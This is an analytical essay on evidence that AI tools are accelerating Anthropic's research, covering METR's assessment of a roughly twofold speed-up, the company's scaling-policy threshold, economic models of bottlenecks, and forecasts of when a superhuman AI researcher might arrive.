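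METR also pointed to its own earlier research on how hard it is to get calibrated answers to questions like these. A larger sample doesn't fix that. If most people overestimate how much AI helps them, as the developers in the 2025 trial did, asking 130 of them gives a more precise estimate that is still too high. The March poll improves on the February survey by being larger and asking for a number, but it still relies on people's own estimates.

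In the same month, METR (2026) described a larger and more detailed survey than Anthropic's. It asks people how much more value they produce thanks to AI tools, repeating one question for March 2025, 2026 and 2027. It also asks how they divide their working time and how much they would have to be paid to give up the tools. Asking about value should help, because the value of someone's work can rise much less than its volume if the extra output is work they would previously have left undone. The payment question should also help a little, since naming a price takes more thought than naming a multiple.

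By October, Anthropic staff estimated in informal emoji polls on Slack that they were about 12 times as productive with the most capable internal model as they would be without AI. The Indian Express notes that this was double what they had reported for Claude Mythos 5 a few months before.

The figures of four, six and twelve aren't directly comparable, because the March figure is a median and the October one an average. If nine people answer 4 and a tenth answers 84, the median is 4 and the average is 12. The people who click on an emoji to respond may also be the keenest users. METR regarded the polls as very weak evidence because they took so little effort, and because an individual's gain isn't the same as the company's. Still, answers doubled within months in polls that seem to have been similar, which is some evidence that the newer models help more.

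### How fast the models improve

METR's November assessment of Anthropic examines progress in the models, the output that matters most for the pace of AI development. METR concluded that, as of October 2026, the company was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not have been surprised if the true multiple were 1.3 or 3.

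The assessment ran from August 12 to October 29. According to Zvi Mowshowitz, who quotes it at length in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, METR conducted about 15 interviews and saw internal test scores, data on training and computing power, staff surveys, and documents about research that agents had done autonomously. METR did not try out the unreleased models. Its full report was about 100 pages long before Anthropic's redactions.

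The main published number comes from AECI, Anthropic's version of an Epoch AI index that combines many benchmarks into a single score. METR found that the score rose 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

Three of the models behind this estimate, which Anthropic finished training between July and October, were still unreleased, and they affect the result a good deal. The system card for Claude Haiku 5.5 had given an acceleration of 1.7. METR says its own figure is higher because it includes newer models, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). Mowshowitz adds that someone who looked only at public models could still argue for a single jump, with Mythos, and no lasting change.

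A one-time jump in the index can look like a lasting rise in its growth rate for a while. Suppose the index normally gains 10 points a year, and one unusually good model adds an extra 5. The index gains 15 points that year, 1.5 times the normal rate, then 10 the next. If the growth rate itself had risen to 15, the index would keep gaining 15 points a year. Several strong models in a row, like the three unreleased ones, are therefore better evidence of a lasting change than one outstanding model would be.

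The confidence interval is also narrower than the real uncertainty. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), a consultant's reading of the assessment, the interval covers errors in each model's score but not the choice of which models to include. It also doesn't cover the choice of scale, because combining benchmark results into one number requires an assumption about how hard the tasks are relative to one another. For example, the longest job a model can finish might take a person one hour in the first year, two in the second and four in the third. The rate of progress has doubled if every extra hour counts equally, because the model gained one hour and then two, but it has stayed the same if every doubling counts equally.

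When METR changed its assumption about how difficulty is distributed, the estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9, and most of these alternatives fitted the data about equally well. The published index alone is therefore compatible with anything from a slight acceleration to nearly a tripling. METR's conclusion of "around twice" also rests on evidence that isn't public, and even with that evidence the team was not unanimous.

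The figure could be too high or too low for other reasons. The index covers tasks that are easy to verify, so it may exaggerate improvement on the open-ended questions where agents have done worst. Anthropic's progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make an ordinary year look fast. But further automation could speed up progress more than estimated.

### How much of the acceleration is due to AI

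Even if a doubling were certain, it would not show that AI had caused it. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute is not the explanation. It attributes about 80% of the current acceleration to AI but calls that number very uncertain. Other causes probably played a large part in late 2025. Rodriguez explains in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* that a burst of hiring, a large amount of new data or a research breakthrough may have started the acceleration but could not explain why it has lasted.

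Anthropic's staff did not agree either. One researcher told METR that people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement, but that they now tried far more ideas with AI. Another thought hiring was probably the biggest factor, and both could be right about their own teams.

METR's numbers, taken at face value, give a rough estimate of AI's contribution. If progress is running at 1.9 times the old rate, the extra progress is 0.9 of the old rate, and AI's 80% share of that is 0.72. Assuming the causes simply add up, AI alone would have raised the pace to about 1.7 times the old rate. For AI alone to have doubled the pace, progress from all causes would have to be running at 2.25 times the old rate, which is within METR's range but above its central estimate.

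If most of this acceleration came from AI assisting researchers, as METR heard, a company can roughly double its pace without giving agents control of its research agenda. The index would rise at the same rate whether a researcher who now tries far more ideas thought of them all herself or took half of them from Claude.

### Whether Anthropic has crossed its own threshold

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* has a threshold for dramatically faster progress due to AI, and METR's assessment is directly relevant to it. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) summarizes the threshold as two conditions. First, Anthropic must observe or expect progress in overall capabilities at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to AI R&D. Second, the acceleration must be plausibly attributable to AI automating that work rather than to faster growth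 in computing power or other inputs.

METR's estimate answers a slightly different question:

| | Policy threshold, as Cotra summarizes it | METR's estimate |
|---|---|---|
| What improves | Overall capabilities | Performance on well-specified tasks |
| Compared with | The fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much | The average rate from March 2024 to October 2025 |
| Role of AI | The acceleration is plausibly attributable to AI | All causes count, with a separate estimate that AI accounts for about 80% |
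| When | Now or expected | October 2026 |

The choice of baseline could easily decide whether growth counts as doubled. Suppose the index gained 10 points a year during METR's baseline period but had once sustained 12. Growth of 19 points a year would be 1.9 times METR's baseline but only about 1.6 times the faster rate. The word "expect" makes the threshold easier to meet, since a company that is at 1.9 and still accelerating should expect to reach 2 soon.

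The requirement about AI's role is also vague enough to affect the conclusion. METR's central figures fall short if AI has to account for the whole doubling, but comfortably meet the requirement if AI only has to be a plausible main cause. The looser reading seems closer to Cotra's wording, and she concludes that Anthropic has already crossed the threshold. She works at METR but had no part in the assessment and did not see the unredacted report.

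### Whether Anthropic and METR disagree

The public version of Anthropic's August Risk Report described the speed-up from AI as significant but less than twofold. Brinsa recounts that the private version was less definite, with a central estimate just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but that the actual speed-up was plausibly above two already. METR calculated from figures in the private report that one of the company's leading indicators implied a 1.97-fold acceleration, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

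The disagreement is more about wording than numbers. An estimate just under two, with a wide margin on both sides, is compatible with the public sentence but gives a reader almost the opposite impression. METR judged that the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring", according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR found it plausible that the models of July 15 had already crossed the threshold, but agreed with Anthropic that the risk of a catastrophe from those models was low.

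In September Anthropic still reported no sustained doubling that it could attribute to AI. Its system card for Claude Opus 5.5 that month put the speed-up at 1.5 or more, by Mowshowitz's account. Both statements are consistent with METR's November estimate of 1.9. That figure falls within "1.5 or more", and it covers newer models and acceleration from all causes, whereas Anthropic's statement about doubling concerned only the part due to AI. A trend less than a year old would also be hard to call sustained.

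By November, Anthropic and METR were closer to agreement. Anthropic had warned in its S-1 that it "may imminently meet" the threshold, and it was now treating the threshold as reached. Anthropic's Sam McCandlish wrote that many of METR's conclusions matched his own, though he found it hard to say exactly how much AI was speeding up the research. According to ETV Bharat, he also promised a report with Anthropic's own analysis, including where the company stands in relation to its policy.

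METR's judgment deserves a fair amount of trust, despite the redactions. KSL notes that the organization takes no payment for this work, although AI companies give it access to their models. According to Mowshowitz, its team had not expected a substantial acceleration, and Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher who follows the subject closely, had forecast only 1.15 to 1.3 for the year. People whose conclusions go against their own forecasts are less likely to have just found what they were looking for. But both METR's and Anthropic's researchers were quite uncertain about how to combine the hidden evidence.

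The index's next readings may be harder to interpret because Anthropic has begun to slow itself down deliberately. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* reports that the company moved the start of pretraining for its next model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks, to improve security and alignment. It will also wait 14 days before using each new frontier model in research on making later ones more capable. If 19 points of progress that would have taken 12 months take 13 and a half, the annual rate falls to about 17 points and the measured acceleration falls from 1.9 to 1.7, even if AI helps researchers as much as before.

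## Why faster work has not brought equally faster progress

Anthropic's engineers merge about eight times as much code as they did before agents, but METR estimates that the company's models are improving only about twice as fast. Both figures can be right, because a team that gets its code sooner may still have to wait for a training run, a colleague's approval or a good idea. The size of the gap depends on how much of the work is still slow and whether the team can find ways around the slow parts.

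### Amdahl's law

Suppose one of the mathematics team's projects used to take 100 hours, 50 on code and 50 on everything else. If agents make the coding eight times as fast, the code takes 6.25 hours and the rest still takes 50. The project then takes 56.25 hours, so the team works 1.78 times as fast as before.

The same reasoning applies to any project. Let *p* be the share of the original time that agents speed up, and *s* the factor by which they speed it up. If the whole project used to take one unit of time, the unchanged part still takes 1 − *p* and the faster part takes *p*/*s*. The overall speed-up *S* is the old time divided by the new time:

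**S = 1 ÷ ((1 − p) + p/s)**

Engineers call this Amdahl's law, after the computer designer Gene Amdahl, who made the argument in 1967 about machines with many processors. If coding had taken 80 of the original 100 hours, the same agents would have made the team 3.33 times as fast. With *p* at 0.5, even instant coding would only double the team's pace, because the other 50 hours would remain. One of Owen's participants thought a good agent could automate 60% of his time, which would make him at most 2.5 times as fast.

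The formula assumes that a project needs the same amount of code and other work no matter how quickly the code can be written. That is reasonable for a small job like installing a monitoring script. Over a whole quarter, though, a team that can write code quickly will probably work differently. It might save other work by writing more code, such as a program to sort through results that somebody used to read by hand. Its progress could then exceed the formula's limit. It might also write a lot of code that it doesn't need.

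Anthropic's mix of work has clearly changed. If every project still needed the same amount of code, eight times as much code would mean eight times as many projects. But if half of the work is as slow as ever, Amdahl's law implies that the number of projects could at most double. Either the extra code is replacing other work or much of it adds little.

### Whether more labor can make up for scarce compute

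Much of the slow half of research consists of experiments that need chips. Economists use the elasticity of substitution to describe how easily one input can make up for a shortage of another. At zero, more of one input is useless without more of the other, as with left and right shoes. At higher values, a team can make up for less computing power with more labor from people or agents, perhaps by designing smaller experiments or catching bugs before a run starts.

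If labor and compute have equal weight, a standard formula is:

**outputʳ = ½ × laborʳ + ½ × computeʳ, where r = 1 − 1 ÷ elasticity**

Suppose labor rises eightfold and compute stays the same. With an elasticity of 0.5, *r* is −1, so 1 ÷ output = ½ × ⅛ + ½ = 0.5625, and output rises to 1.78 times its original level, matching the earlier Amdahl's law result for a half-automated project. As the elasticity approaches 1, the formula becomes √labor × √compute, and output rises to 2.83 times its original level.

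| Increase in labor, with compute fixed | Output at an elasticity of 0.5 | Output at an elasticity of 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 1.33 | 1.41 |
| 8 times | 1.78 | 2.83 |
| 100 times | 1.98 | 10 |

The two elasticities give almost the same result when labor doubles, but very different ones when it rises a hundredfold. This makes the elasticity hard to estimate from the past, because AI companies have increased staff and chips together, so there is little evidence of what would happen if only labor grew. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites estimates that staff at leading companies grew two- to threefold a year and the world's stock of AI chips about 3.3-fold.

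Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu tried to get around this by using changes in the relative price of labor and compute. Cunningham and colleagues, including Whitfill and Wu, call the findings inconclusive. The data are poor, and it is unclear whether experiments have to grow along with the models they are meant to improve. If an idea's value shows only in a test that uses 1% of the final model's compute, a model that uses ten times as much compute needs tests ten times as large, and clever researchers can't do much about it. If small tests are enough, extra labor contributes much more to progress.

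An experiment would be more informative than reanalyzing existing data. Cunningham and colleagues suggest giving teams random amounts of labor and compute, or, more cheaply, asking managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both. However, the managers would have to distinguish a 33% gain from a 41% gain, and people have misjudged their own productivity by much more than that difference.

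The same uncertainty affects what METR's assessment implies. If AI has raised Anthropic's pace about 1.7-fold, the equal-weights formula implies 2.9 times as much effective labor at an elasticity of 1, and 5.7 times at 0.5. Agents could still add a great deal at an elasticity of 1, but at 0.5 the company would be close to a twofold limit on its speedup, which it could raise only with more chips.

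### What eight times as much code implies

In his July note, Kwa tries to estimate a researcher's total output from Anthropic's eightfold code figure. Unlike the 8 in the Amdahl example, which was a speed, Anthropic's figure is an amount of code, so it also depends on how long people spend coding. Kwa assumes that researchers used to spend half their time on code and that they divide their time in whatever way produces the most research.

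Under those assumptions, the result hardly depends on how well code can replace other work:

| Elasticity between code and other work | Coding speed-up needed for eight times the code | Share of time now spent coding | Rise in a researcher's output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 114 times | 3.5% | 2.6 times |
| 0.5 | 23 times | 17% | 2.7 times |
| 1 | 8 times | 50% | 2.8 times |
| 2 | 4.8 times | 83% | 2.9 times |

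If code is a poor replacement for other work, researchers spend less of their time coding as it gets faster. Producing eight times the code would then require an extreme speed-up in coding, which would free almost half of their day. If code is a good replacement, researchers spend most of the day coding, so a smaller speed-up is enough. Kwa thinks that coding has sped up by a factor of less than 23 and still takes more than 17% of researchers' time, so he rules out elasticities of substitution much below 0.5.

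This reasoning depends on researchers using their time well. Kwa takes the amount of code as evidence that more code is useful, but someone who doubts this could take the same figure as evidence that researchers write too much. Kwa accepts that convenience, enjoyment and company policy also affect how people spend their time. Companies like to publish figures on code, which gives staff some reason to produce it.

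The figure also counts lines of code, and developers in METR's 2025 trial wrote between 1.22 and 2.57 times as many lines for a task when they could use AI. Adjusting for this with Kwa's central guess of 1.83 reduces the increase in code from 8 times to 4.4 times, and the increase in research output to about 2.1 times (the square root of 4.4, at an elasticity of 1). His colleague Nate Rush suggests that agents' code may be 1.5 times as long and that about half of what remains after adjusting for length may have very little value. That would leave roughly 2.5 times as much real code and only about 1.6 times as much research output.

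Kwa's best reply is that padding probably doesn't explain the rise in code per person since late 2025, because newer models are not much wordier than the models of that time. By the end of 2025, agents already wrote most of the code, and code per person was 2.5 times its old level. It then rose to 5.8 times the old level in the next quarter and 8 times in the quarter after that. Even if the first increase was all padding, useful code would have risen 3.2-fold and research output about 1.8-fold. This doesn't fully answer Rush, because people may have started to request more code of little value as it became easier to produce.

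A company's progress also depends on compute, so when its researchers get more done with the same chips, its progress speeds up by less than their output rises. Ryan Greenblatt suggests estimating the speed-up by raising the gain in labor to the power of 0.55 and the gain in compute to the power of 0.45, then multiplying the two. By this estimate, if each researcher gets 2.83 times as much done with the same chips, the company's research speeds up 1.77-fold. Doubling its pace would take a 3.5-fold gain in labor. The speed-up Anthropic reported in April, which was well short of twofold, is therefore consistent with agents having more than doubled its researchers' output.

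### The slow steps

Anthropic has described human review as a bottleneck. As Claude wrote more code, people could not check it fast enough, and the company called this a textbook case of Amdahl's law, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*. If a change used to take eight hours to write and two to review, and writing now takes one, review has gone from a fifth of the total time to two-thirds.

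A company can also automate some of the review. An automated Claude reviewer now checks every change before it enters Anthropic's codebase. In a retrospective analysis, Anthropic found that the reviewer would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past failures of claude.ai. This should save people time, but the reviewer would have missed too many of those bugs to replace human reviewers yet.

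Working code can still run an experiment that proves nothing, and testing an idea may take much longer than having it. Google DeepMind's *Conjecture Machines* (2026), an essay that draws on interviews with ten of the company's researchers and engineers, describes this problem across the sciences. The microbiologist José Penadés spent most of a decade working out how a family of superbugs spreads antibiotic resistance. After two days, Google's Co-Scientist agent ranked his unpublished explanation first among five. An agent that suggests the right idea early can save years of testing wrong ones, but somebody still has to grow the bacteria to test it.

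A computer can score many AI experiments within minutes, so work like making a model run faster on the same chips avoids the long waits of laboratory biology. New architectures can take much longer to test because their advantages may not appear until a large, expensive training run. For this reason, Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to help more with work like speeding up existing models than with developing new architectures.

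Large training runs compete for scarce compute with thousands of smaller experiments and with the agents themselves. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that OpenAI used only about 10% of its research compute for final training runs in 2024 and the rest for experiments. In July 2026 OpenAI reported that the share going to its coding agents had grown a hundredfold in six months, though there is no public figure for the share itself.

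It is harder to show that compute is already holding progress back. OpenAI expects compute to matter more as other bottlenecks shrink, but also reports that the number of experiments per researcher reached a record in August. Its researchers had more chips and better agents than in 2025, so it is unclear which was responsible. According to Infobae, METR saw no sign at Anthropic that a shortage of algorithms, compute or data would stop further progress over the next 12 months. METR changed its understanding of these bottlenecks several times during the assessment and has little confidence in this conclusion. Outsiders can't check it because, as Mowshowitz points out, Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks.

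Some of the extra output also comes from work that people would previously have skipped. One programmer who replied to Kwa described testing many more product ideas than before but finding good ones about as often. Kwa already assumes in his model that each additional line of code is worth less than the last, so discounting his result further for low-value code could count the same problem twice. A researcher who tests an idea she would once have skipped will usually learn little, but the occasional success may be worth more than the effort spent on all the failed tests.

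Agents' mistakes can cancel the time they save. Suppose a task takes a researcher eight hours by hand. With an agent, she spends an hour explaining the task and another checking the result. If the agent has failed, she then does the task herself. Her average time with the agent is two hours plus eight hours times the failure rate. The Next Web reports that Claude succeeded on 76% of Anthropic's most complex, open-ended engineering problems in May, 50 percentage points more than six months earlier. At the earlier success rate of 26%, she would average 7.9 hours and gain almost nothing. At 76%, she would average 3.9 hours and work about twice as fast. If the agent's errors were hard to spot, she would gain less, because she would either check for longer or build on a wrong result.

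Choosing what to work on takes little time, but it is still a bottleneck because poor choices waste the rest of the project. That waste can explain why progress has only doubled. The hours spent planning are too few to explain it. If planning takes up 5% of a project, a company that made everything else instant would be 20 times as fast.

The NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible, suggests how much research time goes into ideas that fail. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* reports that contributors made training 33 times faster in 82 steps, and that two of the most active said in interviews that they had spent most of their time on failed ideas. A researcher who chose ideas better, so that one in five worked instead of one in ten, would double her progress without coding faster or using more chips.

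It is less clear whether people's judgment limits progress now. The best models already choose small experiments about as well as strong experts, and in Anthropic's work on ten safety failures, agents did no better when they started from a researcher's idea. But those tests had a fixed target. If people at a company still choose the targets, faster agents get more done toward each one, but the company loses much of that benefit when people choose a poor target.

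### When AI progress could sustain itself

Better models help researchers find better algorithms, which make the next models better. Cunningham and colleagues ask how strong this loop would have to be for what they call self-sustaining acceleration, in which progress keeps accelerating without more researchers or chips.

They measure each link in the loop by an elasticity, here meaning the percentage by which one quantity grows when another grows by 1%. Progress accelerates by itself if:

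**return to research × response of research effort to AI capabilities × response of AI capabilities to better algorithms > 1**

The return to research compares growth in algorithmic efficiency with growth in research effort. Algorithmic efficiency rises when training a model to a given level takes less computing power. Efficiency and effort have both roughly tripled each year, so Cunningham and colleagues set the return at 1. They set the third link at 6.5, which means that tripling efficiency adds about seven points to the Epoch Capabilities Index. The loop is then self-sustaining if the second link is stronger than 1 ÷ 6.5, or about 0.15, which means that each additional point on the index must raise research effort by more than about 15%.

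Suppose a company triples its algorithmic efficiency in a year and its models gain seven points. To keep up that pace, its research effort also has to triple. If each point adds about 15% to research effort, the better models supply roughly the whole increase. At 9% per point, they supply less than a doubling, and the company has to make up the difference with more people and chips.

Cunningham and colleagues estimate that productivity currently grows by about 9% for each point that a model's capability score rises. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in early 2025, when it was unclear whether AI sped up engineering at all. Anthropic's staff have since reported producing four times as much, which is equivalent to 9% growth per point, compounded over 16 points. The true rate is probably lower, because staff tend to overestimate their gains and labor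 is only part of research effort.

However, 9% is an average over a period in which agents became much more useful. If the whole fourfold gain had come with the last eight points, the recent rate would already be above the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues similarly think the loop is strengthening, because going from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers far more than going from GPT-1 to GPT-2, and each new generation can take over work the last one couldn't do reliably.

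The 15% threshold is also uncertain. Some estimates of algorithmic progress are much higher, up to tenfold a year when they include every stage of training. With that figure and the other values unchanged, the return to research would be about 2.1 and the threshold about 7%, which is below the current estimate of 9%. But research effort has probably grown faster than threefold now that companies run so many agents, which lowers the return and raises the threshold. The calculation shows which numbers matter, but it is too rough to establish whether Anthropic has crossed the threshold.

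METR found that Anthropic's pace of progress has roughly doubled, which is consistent with a feedback loop still below the threshold for sustaining itself. The company has also been adding staff and chips, and a faster pace that depends on them is not self-sustaining. A burst of progress could also fade. For example, suppose two processes each account for half of a model's computing cost, and agents make one of them ten times as efficient but can't improve the other. The whole model becomes 1.8 times as efficient, and further work on the first process could never make the model more than twice as efficient as it was originally.

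In a July note published by METR (2026), Cunningham and Whitfill write that they do not find the evidence for any of these bottlenecks overwhelming and cannot rule out a long and rapid acceleration. Their caution seems right, since researchers have barely measured the link from better models to research effort. Research judgment also matters most at that link, because a model with poor judgment adds less to research however well it writes code.

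### What forecasts assume about research judgment

The AI Futures Project, which forecasts AI development, changed its forecast five days after METR published its assessment. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) now all expect a "superhuman AI researcher" to arrive in 2027, assuming companies do not deliberately slow down much. By their definition, it will have arrived when a company would rather rely only on AI researchers than have the world's best human researchers without any AI. Daniel Kokotajlo, the most aggressive forecaster among them, had previously given it a 50% chance of arriving before 2029.

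In August, the group's favorite method was to extrapolate how much AI speeds up software engineers until coding would be fully automated (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*). One of the group's main methods in November instead extrapolates AI's research judgment. If that judgment keeps improving at its recent rate, the superhuman researcher arrives in July or September 2027, depending on how the calculation treats uncertainty.

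A second method uses the group's full simulation and keeps only the runs in which AI has sped up progress 1.7-fold by November 2026, as METR's figures imply. The median run reaches the milestone in February 2027. In that run, agents' research judgment matches a median researcher's by September 2026.

That level of judgment is inferred from the speed-up rather than measured directly. The simulation selects runs with good judgment because good judgment is one way to explain such fast progress. But METR heard that most of the gain came from AI assisting researchers. If people chose most of the ideas and agents just helped them test more, the speed-up would be weaker evidence that agents could choose well alone. The method also depends on METR's figure of 1.7 being about right, and before the assessment, even the group's most aggressive forecast gave such a speed-up less than a 4% chance.

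The group's other methods give somewhat later dates. Extrapolating from what staff say about their own productivity gives mid-2028. Extrapolating from Anthropic's automation levels gives late 2027, but this assumes that agents take over tasks like choosing the agenda at the same rate as other tasks.

*My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025), from the AI safety organization Redwood Research, forecasts slower progress. It forecasts that AI is unlikely to complete month-long tasks with 80% reliability by the start of 2028, and that even if it did, full automation of AI research would be unlikely to follow in time. The forecast is more than a year old and predates the acceleration METR measured, so its dates deserve little weight now. Its distinction between finishing a long task and running research without people is still useful, because someone must first decide that the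 task is worth doing.

Cunningham and colleagues describe a more current version of the view that progress will be slower, without endorsing it or giving dates. In this version, agents might keep getting better at improving whatever benchmarks can measure but stay weak at major breakthroughs and at qualities like vision or taste. Progress would then speed up in coding and mathematics but much less elsewhere, unless one of the agents' narrow discoveries proved more widely useful.

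| View | When AI could replace human researchers | What it assumes about agents setting direction |
|---|---|---|
| Lifland and colleagues, extrapolating judgment | July or September 2027 | Agents' judgment keeps improving at its recent rate |
| Lifland and colleagues, simulation | February 2027 (median) | Agents already had a median researcher's judgment in September 2026, and automation speeds up further gains |
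| Redwood Research, 2025 | Probably not before 2028 | Agents that finish month-long tasks would still be some way from doing all the research |
| Slower case in Cunningham and colleagues | No date | Agents improve measurable targets, but people remain better at finding major new ideas |

The AI Futures Project's forecasts have changed enough to be a reason for caution. Its *AI Futures Model* (2025) predicted the full automation of coding three to five years later than the group's earlier model had, largely because it expected less speed-up before that point. Eleven months later, the group moved its forecasts sharply earlier. Updating on new evidence is reasonable, but changes this large suggest that the forecasts depend heavily on a few poorly known quantities, including how good agents' judgment is.

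People could still contribute even if the fast forecast is right, because the group's definition compares AI working without people to people working without AI. A company could meet that definition and still make the most progress with people choosing the questions and agents doing the rest.

### Why slow human steps encourage delegation

The mathematics team's project now takes 56.25 hours, of which 50 are not coding. Doubling the coding agents' speed would save about three hours. Suppose that people spend 25 of the 50 non-coding hours planning, reading results and approving requests, and that agents could do this work eight times as fast too. Handing that work to agents would save about 22 hours, cut the project to 34.4 hours and make the team 1.6 times as fast as it is now. Before agents wrote any code, the same change would have made the team only 1.3 times as fast.

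The slow human steps that limit a company's gains, such as answering agents that are waiting for a reply, also become the most rewarding to automate. But companies can often remove these delays without giving up any decisions. OpenAI's research teams used to hold office hours to help colleagues fix broken experiments. Attendance fell in 2026 as coding agents took over the troubleshooting, and one team stopped holding sessions. Researchers now get help sooner, without handing over any choice about what to research.

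Letting agents choose projects is riskier, but it can produce more successes even if they choose worse than people. Suppose people choose ten projects a month and one in five succeeds, which gives two successes. If agents chose the projects as well as doing the work, they might complete thirty a month, and the company would get three successes even if only one in ten succeeded.

The result changes if compute is scarce. If the company only has enough chips for twelve projects a month, the agents' choices yield 1.2 successes and people's choices still yield two. A shortage of chips gives a company a reason to keep its researchers in charge of direction, as long as they choose better than the agents do. If the agents' projects also succeeded one time in five, that reason would be gone, and the company would keep people in charge only if it valued something besides speed, such as understanding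 the reasons for its research direction.
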